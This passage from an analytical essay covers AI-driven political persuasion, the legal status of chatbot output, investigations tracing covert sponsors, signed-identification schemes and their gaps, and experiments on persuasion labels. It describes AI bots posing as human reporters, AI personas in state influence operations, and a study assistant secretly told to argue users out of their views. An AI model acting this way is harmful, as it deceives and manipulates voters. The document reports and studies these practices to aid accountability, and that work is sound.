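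The Free Speech Center reported that the same order also recognised users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", in quotation marks, and let the company assert that right on their behalf. It is hard to see what users would have a right to receive if the output was not speech. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* noted that the defendants did not claim to be listeners and did not seem to claim to be the publishers either, so their role in the First Amendment argument was unclear.

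FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, supported the defendants' attempt to appeal early, which they had no automatic right to do. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE called AI a pervasive tool for communication and finding information. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question.

A district judge's order does not bind other courts, and this one left the main issue open. No appeals court appears to have decided it since. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), written two months after the settlement, still opened by arguing against Conway's sentence about strung-together words.

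### Developers, users and listeners

The best-known argument for protecting AI output predates the lawsuit. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that restricting the output could infringe the rights of three groups of people, even if the program itself has no rights.

Developers are the least convincing of these candidates, though the argument for them is stronger than Salib allows. Companies choose training data and then use human ratings to adjust how a model answers, and Lawfare compares this to a publisher that hires reporters and sets a newspaper's direction. The comparison works well for a refusal to write racist jokes, because someone at the company decided on it, but badly for the rootworm example.

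Users also speak with a model's help. A law that stopped chatbots from drafting leaflets against a school tax would obstruct the people who wanted to hand them out, much as a ban on printing the leaflets would. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, also calls AI the person's instrument. Salib accepts some of this but compares a model to a loudspeaker, which the government may regulate more freely than speech itself. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would give the tool full protection.

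Listeners matter most here, because their claim doesn't require anyone to have chosen the words. The scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argued that a robot's words should be protected if a person finds them meaningful, a position they called "intentionless free speech" (The Laboratorium (2018) reprints a summary). *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay in the journal nonsite.org, tests the idea with a Siri that answers every question with a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping elites. If the average person found that useful, the essay argues, Collins and Skover would have to count it as protected speech. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since American law already protects people who say such things.

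Two Supreme Court decisions gave different weight to listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a rule that made Americans ask in writing for communist propaganda mailed from abroad. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not admit to the country. The Court acknowledged their interest but let a legitimate reason for excluding him override it.

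Salib concludes from *Mandel* that the right to hear is weak when the speaker has no rights. Sunstein thinks *Mandel* is an immigration case from which little follows about listeners in general. Salib replies that in 1945 the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation, because the organiser was already living in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing people to reveal their interest in communism. Austin and Levy go further and say there is no speech to hear. They argue that a chatbot's user has no more right to its output than hikers have to the sound of wind in a forest the government wants to cut down.

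*Lamont* is harder to explain away than Salib suggests, since the Court did speak of the addressee's rights. But even a strong right to listen would do little for a sponsor that wants to stay anonymous. A voter who gets an unsolicited text learns more when the message names its sponsor, so a disclaimer serves the same interest that justifies protecting the message. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about advertising, which it protects largely for the sake of consumers. In 1985 it let Ohio require lawyers to mention certain costs in their ads, because advertisers have little constitutional interest in leaving out accurate facts.

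### Claiming protection and accepting blame

It seems unfair for a sponsor to claim a bot's words as its own speech when the state wants to regulate them, then say they are nobody's speech when an injured person wants compensation. The symmetry argument would prevent this by requiring a sponsor that claims free-speech protection for AI output to accept responsibility for it, and by denying that protection to a sponsor that disowns the output. For example, an airline that told a tribunal its chatbot was a separate entity would have a weak case for claiming the chatbot's output as its own free speech.

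American law often separates the two, however. Suppose a car salesman tells customers that a rival dealer sells stolen cars. His employer may have to pay damages, even if the owner had forbidden such remarks and apologised at once. Even after disowning the words, the employer can still defend itself by showing that they were true.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement that supporters of the civil rights movement had written. The First Amendment protected the paper, though it had not written the text and did not have to agree with it. The Court also held that contradictory information in the paper's own files did not prove that it knew some of the claims were false, because the staff responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have known. The same rule would help a campaign that did not know what its bot was saying about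 the opposing candidate.

Congress created the clearest case of speech protection without matching liability. Social media companies say that their feeds express editorial judgment protected by the First Amendment, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court tentatively agreed for some feeds. Section 230 nevertheless shields the same companies from most liability for the posts in those feeds.

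With foreign sponsors the arrangement is reversed, because the American agent may have First Amendment rights that the sponsor lacks. The Court held in 2020 that foreign affiliates of American organisations have no such rights when they operate abroad. A company like Clock Tower X could still object to a restriction that its foreign client could not, but the ruling doesn't excuse a foreign government's American agent from naming that government.

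The symmetry argument is therefore a poor description of the law but a reasonable proposal for changing it. American courts can already enforce part of it through judicial estoppel, which stops a party that won a case by asserting one thing from asserting the contrary in a later case. The doctrine would apply to a sponsor who had won a defamation case by disowning its bot and then sued the state for silencing the same bot, but not to one who merely held both opinions.

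### A persuasion bot with no speaker

A bot like the one in Wisconsin would be much easier to regulate if its replies were nobody's speech. Legislators could make it identify itself as a machine in every message, or penalise false statements about a candidate without requiring proof that anyone knew they were false. Salib expects rules against deceptive output to survive "with relative ease".

A government with worse motives could use the same freedom. The law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Mandel* barred foreigners from the country for advocating communism. If that decision sets the standard for bots, a state might forbid them to criticise the governor's party. The Court limited this danger in one context in 1992, when it held that a city could ban fighting words in general but could not single out racist insults for punishment. Salib sees some reasons to doubt that this limit applies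 when the speaker has no rights. Treating the sponsor as the speaker would make the limit apply, but it would also make well-intentioned regulation harder.

The view's other drawback is that a law aimed at "whoever said it" would have nobody to punish. Austin and Levy themselves point out that defamation cases at the time of the founding presupposed a defendant who knew what he had said. If a sponsor's bot falsely called a shopkeeper a thief, the sponsor could use this point to argue that words too uncertain to be protected shouldn't be punished either.

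The remedy is to look at what people did. Identifiable people deliberately hired the operator, supplied the material, set the aim and handed over a list of phone numbers. Garcia's lawyers built much of their case this way, treating the chatbot as a defective product. Disclaimer laws that require disclosure of who paid also work when there is no speaker, and a statute could go further by covering anyone who deploys an AI system to persuade more than a certain number of voters.

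Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a harder example, in which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who sought copyright for a picture his software had made, tells the software to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system then picks the targets, writes the attacks and tests which ones spread, and a state bans the practice. Thaler could not copyright the attacks, because American courts require a human author, but he could easily be identified under a law about deployment as the person who deployed the system.

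Such a ban may not be constitutional, since Thaler's instruction is a political opinion in his own words and he acts on it through the machine. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts ask whether human prompts meaningfully shape the results, and thinks that for current chatbots the human link is unbroken. Even if Salib's whole argument is right, a ban on deploying persuasive software would burden people who have something to say.

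A duty to give a name burdens them less. If it covered only the opening text, as in Florida, it would apply to words that a human almost always writes. Those words are the sponsor's speech under both Salib's test and Austin and Levy's.

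## Whether the sponsor can be traced

A duty to disclose the sponsor's name does little about sponsors who ignore it unless someone can identify them. Reporters and researchers usually do this by hand, starting from a website's code, an advertising account or a careless email and working back through the intermediary firms. They identify the operator fairly often and the payer much less often. In three recent cases, the search stalled at different points.

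### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, got an email from a reporter called Michael Chen asking him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Chen already had a title for the article, would accept only written answers and used a generic email address. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies.

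Chen wrote for The Wire by Acutus, a site that had launched four months earlier and called its work independent journalism, though it named no editors, writers or owner. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* made a strong case that it had no human reporters. An AI-text detector classed 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as wholly machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also pointed to automation. Every visitor's browser downloaded the editors' private tools, which included a button for generating a draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. An open database showed that the corrections to a typical article took 44 seconds from first to last. The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

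Johnston had to infer who ran the site. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes as an outside expert and paid unusual attention to New Hampshire, where he is based. It also published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in American drug pricing, ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. The article's internal source log listed statements from PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group and a Novus client. This makes Novus a plausible operator, though a publicist might also promote a site he doesn't run and pitch stories to it.

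The link to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, is less direct. Novus lists the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. About 15 percent of the Acutus articles covered AI, mostly with arguments that Leading the Future also makes. But Targeted Victory may not have used everything Novus offered, and many other people oppose AI regulation. Landymore called the evidence circumstantial and "not a smoking gun" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

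Leading the Future's own denial then provided better evidence of a link to the site. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the group said that it had not known about the site, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had dropped the vendor. The group had no obvious reason to invent this link, but its statement did not name the vendor or show whether anyone at the super PAC asked for the articles. Acutus also ran pieces that favoured cryptocurrency firms, cinema owners and several Republican Senate candidates, so different articles may have had different sponsors.

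Johnston's headline went further by calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have given it $25 million, and so has each of the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the Brockmans acted personally, and that the company has never donated to a super PAC and does not direct this one. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports a text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Leamer wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using the company's name loosely for its president. Outsiders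 can't check, because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that Acutus had published nothing new by August 2026. It argues that chains of consultants and nonprofits exist partly so that the people paying can claim ignorance. That claim may sometimes be true, because a chain that hides the sponsor also lets a vendor act without the sponsor's knowledge.

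### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

In June 2025 the agency that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while similar agenda items usually draw a handful. Public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology.

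Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. But he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for it or how much it cost. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. The parent company is a reasonable place to start looking for the sponsor, but the lobbying firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also has a firm of his own.

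The emails raised a second tracing problem, because each carried the name of a supposed member of the public. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency contacted 172 of the people named and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, three knew nothing about it, and the agency drew no conclusion. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who had not knowingly sent their letter could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were probably not random, since a person surprised by the question may be more likely to answer it.

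Other signs were odd but inconclusive. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address, which could happen if the platform sends letters on supporters' behalf. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had drafted. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the campaign approached more than half a million people from the firm's database and did not use AI, though the firm offers AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he doubted the denial. Whether the campaign used AI matters little to the three people who say they never wrote.

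Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared. Prosecutors could demand the contract, the invoices and whatever records CiviClick kept of people's consent. Reporters have to rely on what participants choose to tell them and on writing to the supposed senders. Two county commissioners in North Carolina wrote to the supposed senders of CiviClick emails they had received in support of a gas pipeline, and the constituents named had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

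### GoLaxy

The Chinese company GoLaxy presents the reverse problem, because researchers know a good deal about the firm but cannot tie it to particular messages. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of its leaked documents in *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025), an essay in The New York Times. The documents describe a system that gathers social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, writes content to suit each target and posts it through AI personas. They also mention profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy told the newspaper that it had not built a bot network or done any work related to elections.

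Leaked documents are good evidence of what a company wanted to build and sell, but weaker evidence of what it did, since a firm looking for government contracts has good reason to exaggerate. Showing that a given post in Taiwan came from GoLaxy would take a list of the company's accounts. Proving that a particular official ordered the post would take a contract or a payment record, because a company with close ties to the Chinese state may still run some campaigns on its own initiative.

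### Partisan news sites without AI

American political groups were running imitation local newspapers before software could write the articles. One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, operates at least six, including the Alaska Navigator and the Peach State Post. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* found them through their Meta advertisements, which named One Nation as the payer. The Navigator's website also names it, in small, faint type at the bottom. The site's address was registered in March 2026, but the site carries an article dated January, which a tool for generating dummy content had added. One Nation has spent at least $198,900 on Meta advertising for the six sites. It doesn't disclose its donors, so readers can trace the sites to a group with obvious aims but not to the people who fund it.

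The Main Street Sentinel, a site on the Democratic side, was harder to trace. It appeared in Michigan in February 2022, spent about $1.4 million on Meta advertisements praising Democrats, and was gone within about a year. The advertisements were labeled as paid for by the site itself. The company listed as its publisher had also formed in February 2022, and its only officer was a registered-agent service.

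Columbia Journalism Review's *One super-PAC’s curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi–news site* (2024) found that Forward Majority Action, a Democratic group, had cited the Sentinel 69 times in its Michigan mailers. The group's files and the Sentinel's web addresses also used the same labels for legislative districts. The magazine said it did not know of any connection, and the group did not respond. The site's funder was still unknown about a year and a half after it closed.

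Advertising records explain most of the difference between these two cases. Meta asks political advertisers for a name, and One Nation gave its own name while the Sentinel gave its masthead. Johnston cited no advertising records for Acutus and relied on code and social connections. Using AI probably helps a covert publisher because a site without reporters has fewer people who might later talk. But it also left Acutus with a database of timestamps that a human newsroom would not have had.

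### What AI developers can see

AI developers have evidence that reporters and social media platforms lack, because people running covert campaigns type their plans into chatbots. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish on accounts they have banned show what developers can and cannot learn from this evidence.

OpenAI's newest report, from October 8, 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at English-language publications. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The internal reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform that the operators apparently controlled through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian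 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI found signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, which earlier reporting had described as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI did not say that this organisation was responsible.

The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI said the accounts seemed to originate in Iran, but it named no person or organisation behind them.

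In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One complained that data centres raise American electricity bills. OpenAI thought the group's operators were probably employees of a private technology company working for provincial governments, which would make the state their sponsor. The other group criticised US tariffs, and its prompts used the vocabulary of China's police system. OpenAI wrote that it "could not establish the operators’ precise institutional affiliation". OpenAI had an interest in the matter because it needs data centres and because accounts connected to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

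Outsiders can't test most of this because they can't read the prompts or the login records. The operators' reports to their bosses are also imperfect evidence, since subordinates like to describe their work as a success. The published cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases are the most notable and novel the company found and "aren’t typical misuse".

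A developer also sees only what passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose website praised Russia's "sovereignty". The accounts OpenAI banned had written social media posts promoting the site, but none of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. The company checked 36 of the articles and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

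### Naming the wrong sponsor

Caution matters because those people in Israel may be knowing collaborators, or they may have accepted what looked like a flattering invitation. OpenAI believes that the Social Research Center's local staff in Latin America did honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. They could lose their jobs if an article named them as Russian agents, and few of its readers would see a later correction.

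The Burke Institute also used the names of people who had nothing to do with it. Its roster included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and it credited a migration study to an Australian professor of food chemistry. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that at least three of its current and former experts were on the list, and that none had heard of the institute. Tracing the campaign through its listed authors would therefore have wrongly implicated these people.

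An earlier mistake involved far more people. In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard tracking about 600 Twitter accounts that it linked to Russian influence. Journalists often cited it as showing what Russian bots were promoting. Internal emails published in 2023 showed that Twitter's staff had worked out which accounts were on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people in the United States and elsewhere. The Alliance answered that it had never called every account a Russian bot and that the press had misread the dashboard. But the list was secret, so the people on it could not object.

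A sponsor can also try to make investigators blame someone else. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the AI debate. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive. People associated with Leading the Future have blamed such inflammatory language for the attacks on him. Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. Without their investigation, readers would naturally have taken the rifle post as evidence about the safety movement.

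Investigators should therefore specify which connections between a sponsor and the speech they have established. The claim that a vendor for Leading the Future used Acutus rests on the group's own statement, while there is very little evidence that OpenAI funded Acutus. Defamation law gives publishers a reason to distinguish such claims, though a weaker one when they write about a large political organisation than about a private person. Fining the wrong sponsor does more harm than publishing a mistaken headline, so a government should need evidence such as a contract, a payment or an admission before it imposes a fine.

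### Identification built in beforehand

Some researchers propose that AI systems carry identification from the start, as cars carry number plates, so that tracing a sponsor doesn't depend on investigation. They have developed three versions, which identify different things.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as which system it runs on, its safety certifications and whom to contact if it misbehaves. The proposal was aimed at accidents and investigations in general. Such an identifier might show which model a texting bot runs on and that Convos deployed it, but not which campaign is paying unless someone adds that information.

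*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, fills part of the gap by extending the protocols that let someone sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the human user, a second identifies the AI agent, and a third, which the user issues, records what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. A website that receives all three can check who authorised the agent and whether a request falls within its permissions.

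*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder can use it on many websites, and neither the issuer nor the websites can link those uses, even if they share their records. A platform could use such credentials to limit each person to a few accounts, which would address much of what the concealment view objects to. The credentials would not identify a sponsor, because they are designed to keep their holders anonymous.

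Standards bodies have taken up the first two ideas. The Internet Engineering Task Force formed a working group in 2025 on ways for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify agents and control their permissions. Most of this work aims to let agents shop, book and retrieve data safely. A website that checks a signed request may learn which company runs the agent but not whom the agent works for.

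American phone networks already have something closer to a register of sponsors. Carriers require businesses that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register themselves and the purpose of their messages with a company called The Campaign Registry. Political senders normally need approval from Campaign Verify as well. But recipients don't see the registration or the approval, and a vendor may register in its own name.

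### A signed chain for 10,000 accounts

Suppose Lakeshore Action, the imaginary super PAC, hires a firm called Northgate to run 10,000 AI-operated accounts on one platform. A chain of digital signatures could link those accounts to Lakeshore. Each party signs documents with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. If someone alters a single character of a signed document, the check fails.

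1. A registrar checks Lakeshore Action's legal identity against official filings and signs a certificate that ties its name to its published key.
2. Lakeshore Action signs a delegation to Northgate. It might allow up to 10,000 accounts, on one platform, about one Senate race, until election day.
3. Northgate gives each account's AI agent a key of its own and signs a credential for it, with limits no wider than those Lakeshore Action set.
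4. The agent signs every message together with the account name and the time, and attaches the three earlier documents.
5. The platform checks all four signatures and displays a line such as "Automated account, run by Northgate for Lakeshore Action".

The campaign needs one certificate, one delegation and 10,000 agent credentials. If each account posts 20 times a day, the platform receives 200,000 messages and checks 800,000 signatures. One core of an ordinary processor can check more than 10,000 signatures a second, so it would finish in less than a minute and a half. The registrar never needs to see a message, whereas foreign-agent filings would include huge numbers of private conversations if they covered every reply.

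The platform could also count the accounts by sponsor. Ten thousand posts against Senator Jones would then appear to readers as one super PAC's posts. Lakeshore Action could cancel its delegation to Northgate, and all 10,000 accounts would lose their standing at once.

The signatures would show that Lakeshore Action had hired Northgate to speak for it on a subject, but not that anyone at Lakeshore Action had read or approved a given sentence. The six positions on attribution could therefore still differ on what Lakeshore Action owes for that sentence.

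### Where the chain breaks

A weakness of this scheme is that sponsors who want to hide will not sign. Northgate could run the same accounts without credentials and pass them off as people. Readers could learn something from a missing signature only if the platform also checked that unsigned accounts belong to humans, which it would do with personhood credentials. Each account would then need either a sponsor's signature or a person's credential, so the requirement would apply to every human user of the platform, most of whom have nothing to do with political advertising.

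Openly available models weaken any part of the scheme that relies on developers. OpenAI could attach identifiers to ChatGPT's output, keep records and ban accounts. No one can do that for a model that an operator runs on its own machines, because the operator can remove whatever the developer put in. OpenAI noted in its June report that China's covert online operations favour such models. Platforms can demand signatures whatever model is used, so they are better placed than developers to do the check.

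Foreign operators raise a different problem because they can use registrars in their own countries. An American platform could refuse certificates from registrars it does not trust, but that would shut out honest foreign speakers along with the FSB. If it accepted those certificates, a friendly registrar in Moscow could certify that the International Burke Institute is what it claims to be. Even an honest registrar checks only that an organisation legally exists, so "Citizens for a Better Tomorrow" would pass without revealing its donors.

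When someone screenshots a signed post or pastes its text into a group chat, the signature is lost even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Clock Tower X's labels disappeared in much the same way when chatbots summarised its pages. But a forger cannot easily attach Lakeshore Action's signature to words it never sent, so the scheme protects sponsors from impersonation better than it informs readers. The New Hampshire robocalls would have been easier to recognise as false if voters had expected a signed call.

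The last weak point is people who lend their names. If a platform gives each person one account, Northgate can pay 10,000 people to hand over theirs. At a hypothetical $20 each, that would cost $200,000, which is too much for a hobbyist but minor for a government. Israel's first contract with Clock Tower X was worth $6 million. But any of the 10,000 participants could expose the scheme. CiviClick's critics suspect a cheaper method, using people's names without asking them.

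### What identification costs in privacy

The nurse who lets a chatbot answer questions about her hospital would have no good option under this scheme. If she signs as its sponsor, a registrar holds her legal name, and every reply can be traced to it. The platform could show readers a pseudonym, but her employer might get the name through a lawsuit, a leak or a sympathetic official. If she doesn't sign, the platform may treat her account as a covert bot and remove it.

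Credentials would also burden people who never use AI. They would each need one to post as a human, and an issuer could refuse or withdraw it. Adler and colleagues recognised this risk and favoured several competing issuers, so that no single government or company would decide who counts as a person online. However, having more issuers makes it easier for one person to collect several credentials, and credentials are useful against fake crowds because each person is limited to one.

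A spending threshold would exempt the nurse from signing as a sponsor, as it would under a disclaimer law, but a paid campaign of 10,000 accounts would still have to name Lakeshore Action. She would need only a personhood credential, which her employer could not use to identify her because it is designed to be unlinkable. The same design would protect anyone who had rented a credential to Northgate, because the issuer could not tell an investigator whose it was.

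## Whether naming the sponsor changes what people believe

A platform that checked Lakeshore Action's signatures could print the super PAC's name beside each automated post. Readers might discount the posts or never notice the name. If naming a sponsor changes nobody's mind, the case for it has to rest on law enforcement, a public record or a right to know who is speaking. Sponsors have a stronger reason to hide if being named changes many minds.

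Researchers have mostly tested notices that a machine wrote a message, and less often notices of who paid for it. How much any notice could change what people believe depends on how persuasive the message is without it.

### How far one conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Those who talked to an AI moved about 13 points more than those who chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by about 8 points, even though they had picked the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation.

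The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. A texting bot has to be brief, so it probably loses some of this advantage. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

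Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could secretly change people's views during ordinary use. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and had registered voters in three states use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions. Some got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept an unmodified assistant, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

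Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

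This result should calm the fear that a company could swing an election by quietly turning a popular chatbot on its users. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, though they note that a small effect could matter in a close race. The result is less reassuring about hired campaigns. The covert assistant hid that it was arguing for anything. "John with Friends for Peace" argued openly but hid who was behind him, and the fake commenters in the Zurich experiment also argued openly, so these bots have more in common with the 21-point conversation than with the 1-point one.

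The experiment also left out several things a covert sponsor might do, such as running many fake accounts or planting slanted websites for chatbots to find, and it did not compare a named sponsor with an unnamed one. It did show that people can recognise persuasion and still be swayed by it, since participants in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

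Open persuasion is also limited because few people answer. If all the roughly 10,000 voters who replied to the Wisconsin texts had shifted as much as the participants did, an optimistic assumption for a contested election, the bot would have shifted about 2,100 people.

### Labels that say a machine wrote the message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the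 argument was. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, and the data are consistent with an effect of at most about 2 points either way.

Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label with 1,500 British participants, who talked live with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout, although 97.8 percent remembered the label.

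The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. A voter who thinks John is a volunteer would learn more from the label. Even then, it might not make him less persuasive, because in an earlier experiment that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

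AI labels have more effect on images, which people tend to take as evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. In one of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, about a seventh of the typical spread in people's answers. A "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The AI label barely changed whether people said they would share the post.

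Some experiments do find a penalty for AI text, often because they ask people to rate it instead of measuring whether it changed their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that the label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect. People can apparently give a text a lower rating and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

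### AI labels on campaign advertisements

An AI label on a campaign advertisement can hurt the candidate who used the technology. Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed about 1,000 people advertisements for invented county commission candidates, with the label Michigan requires, the one Florida requires or no label. Brennen told Marketplace, in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that the labels lowered ratings of the candidates, though the effects were "pretty small". On attack advertisements, the label hurt the attacker and did not help the person attacked. As many as 37 percent of participants did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

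The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found a similar penalty, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The foundation made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without. Approval fell sharply when the AI disclaimer appeared, even on the version that used no AI. Many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimer rules do harm, but the result is consistent with the university's.

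These findings give campaigns a reason to leave the label off, and campaigns seem to be doing so. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran detectors on material from American candidates and classed 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images as AI-made. Almost none of the AI-made material carried a disclosure, and detection errors would have to be very large to explain that. State laws requiring disclosure or banning some uses had little or no effect on how much AI the detectors found. The paper recommends making campaigns report what they spend on AI, which would move the disclosure requirement from the message to the campaign's financial reports.

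### Labels that say who paid

Notices of payment often fail because people don't look at them. Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible transparency*, tracked the eye movements of 177 people viewing political advertisements on Facebook. Most never looked at the disclaimer, even in a version the researchers had designed to stand out. That version did make more people aware that they had seen an advertisement.

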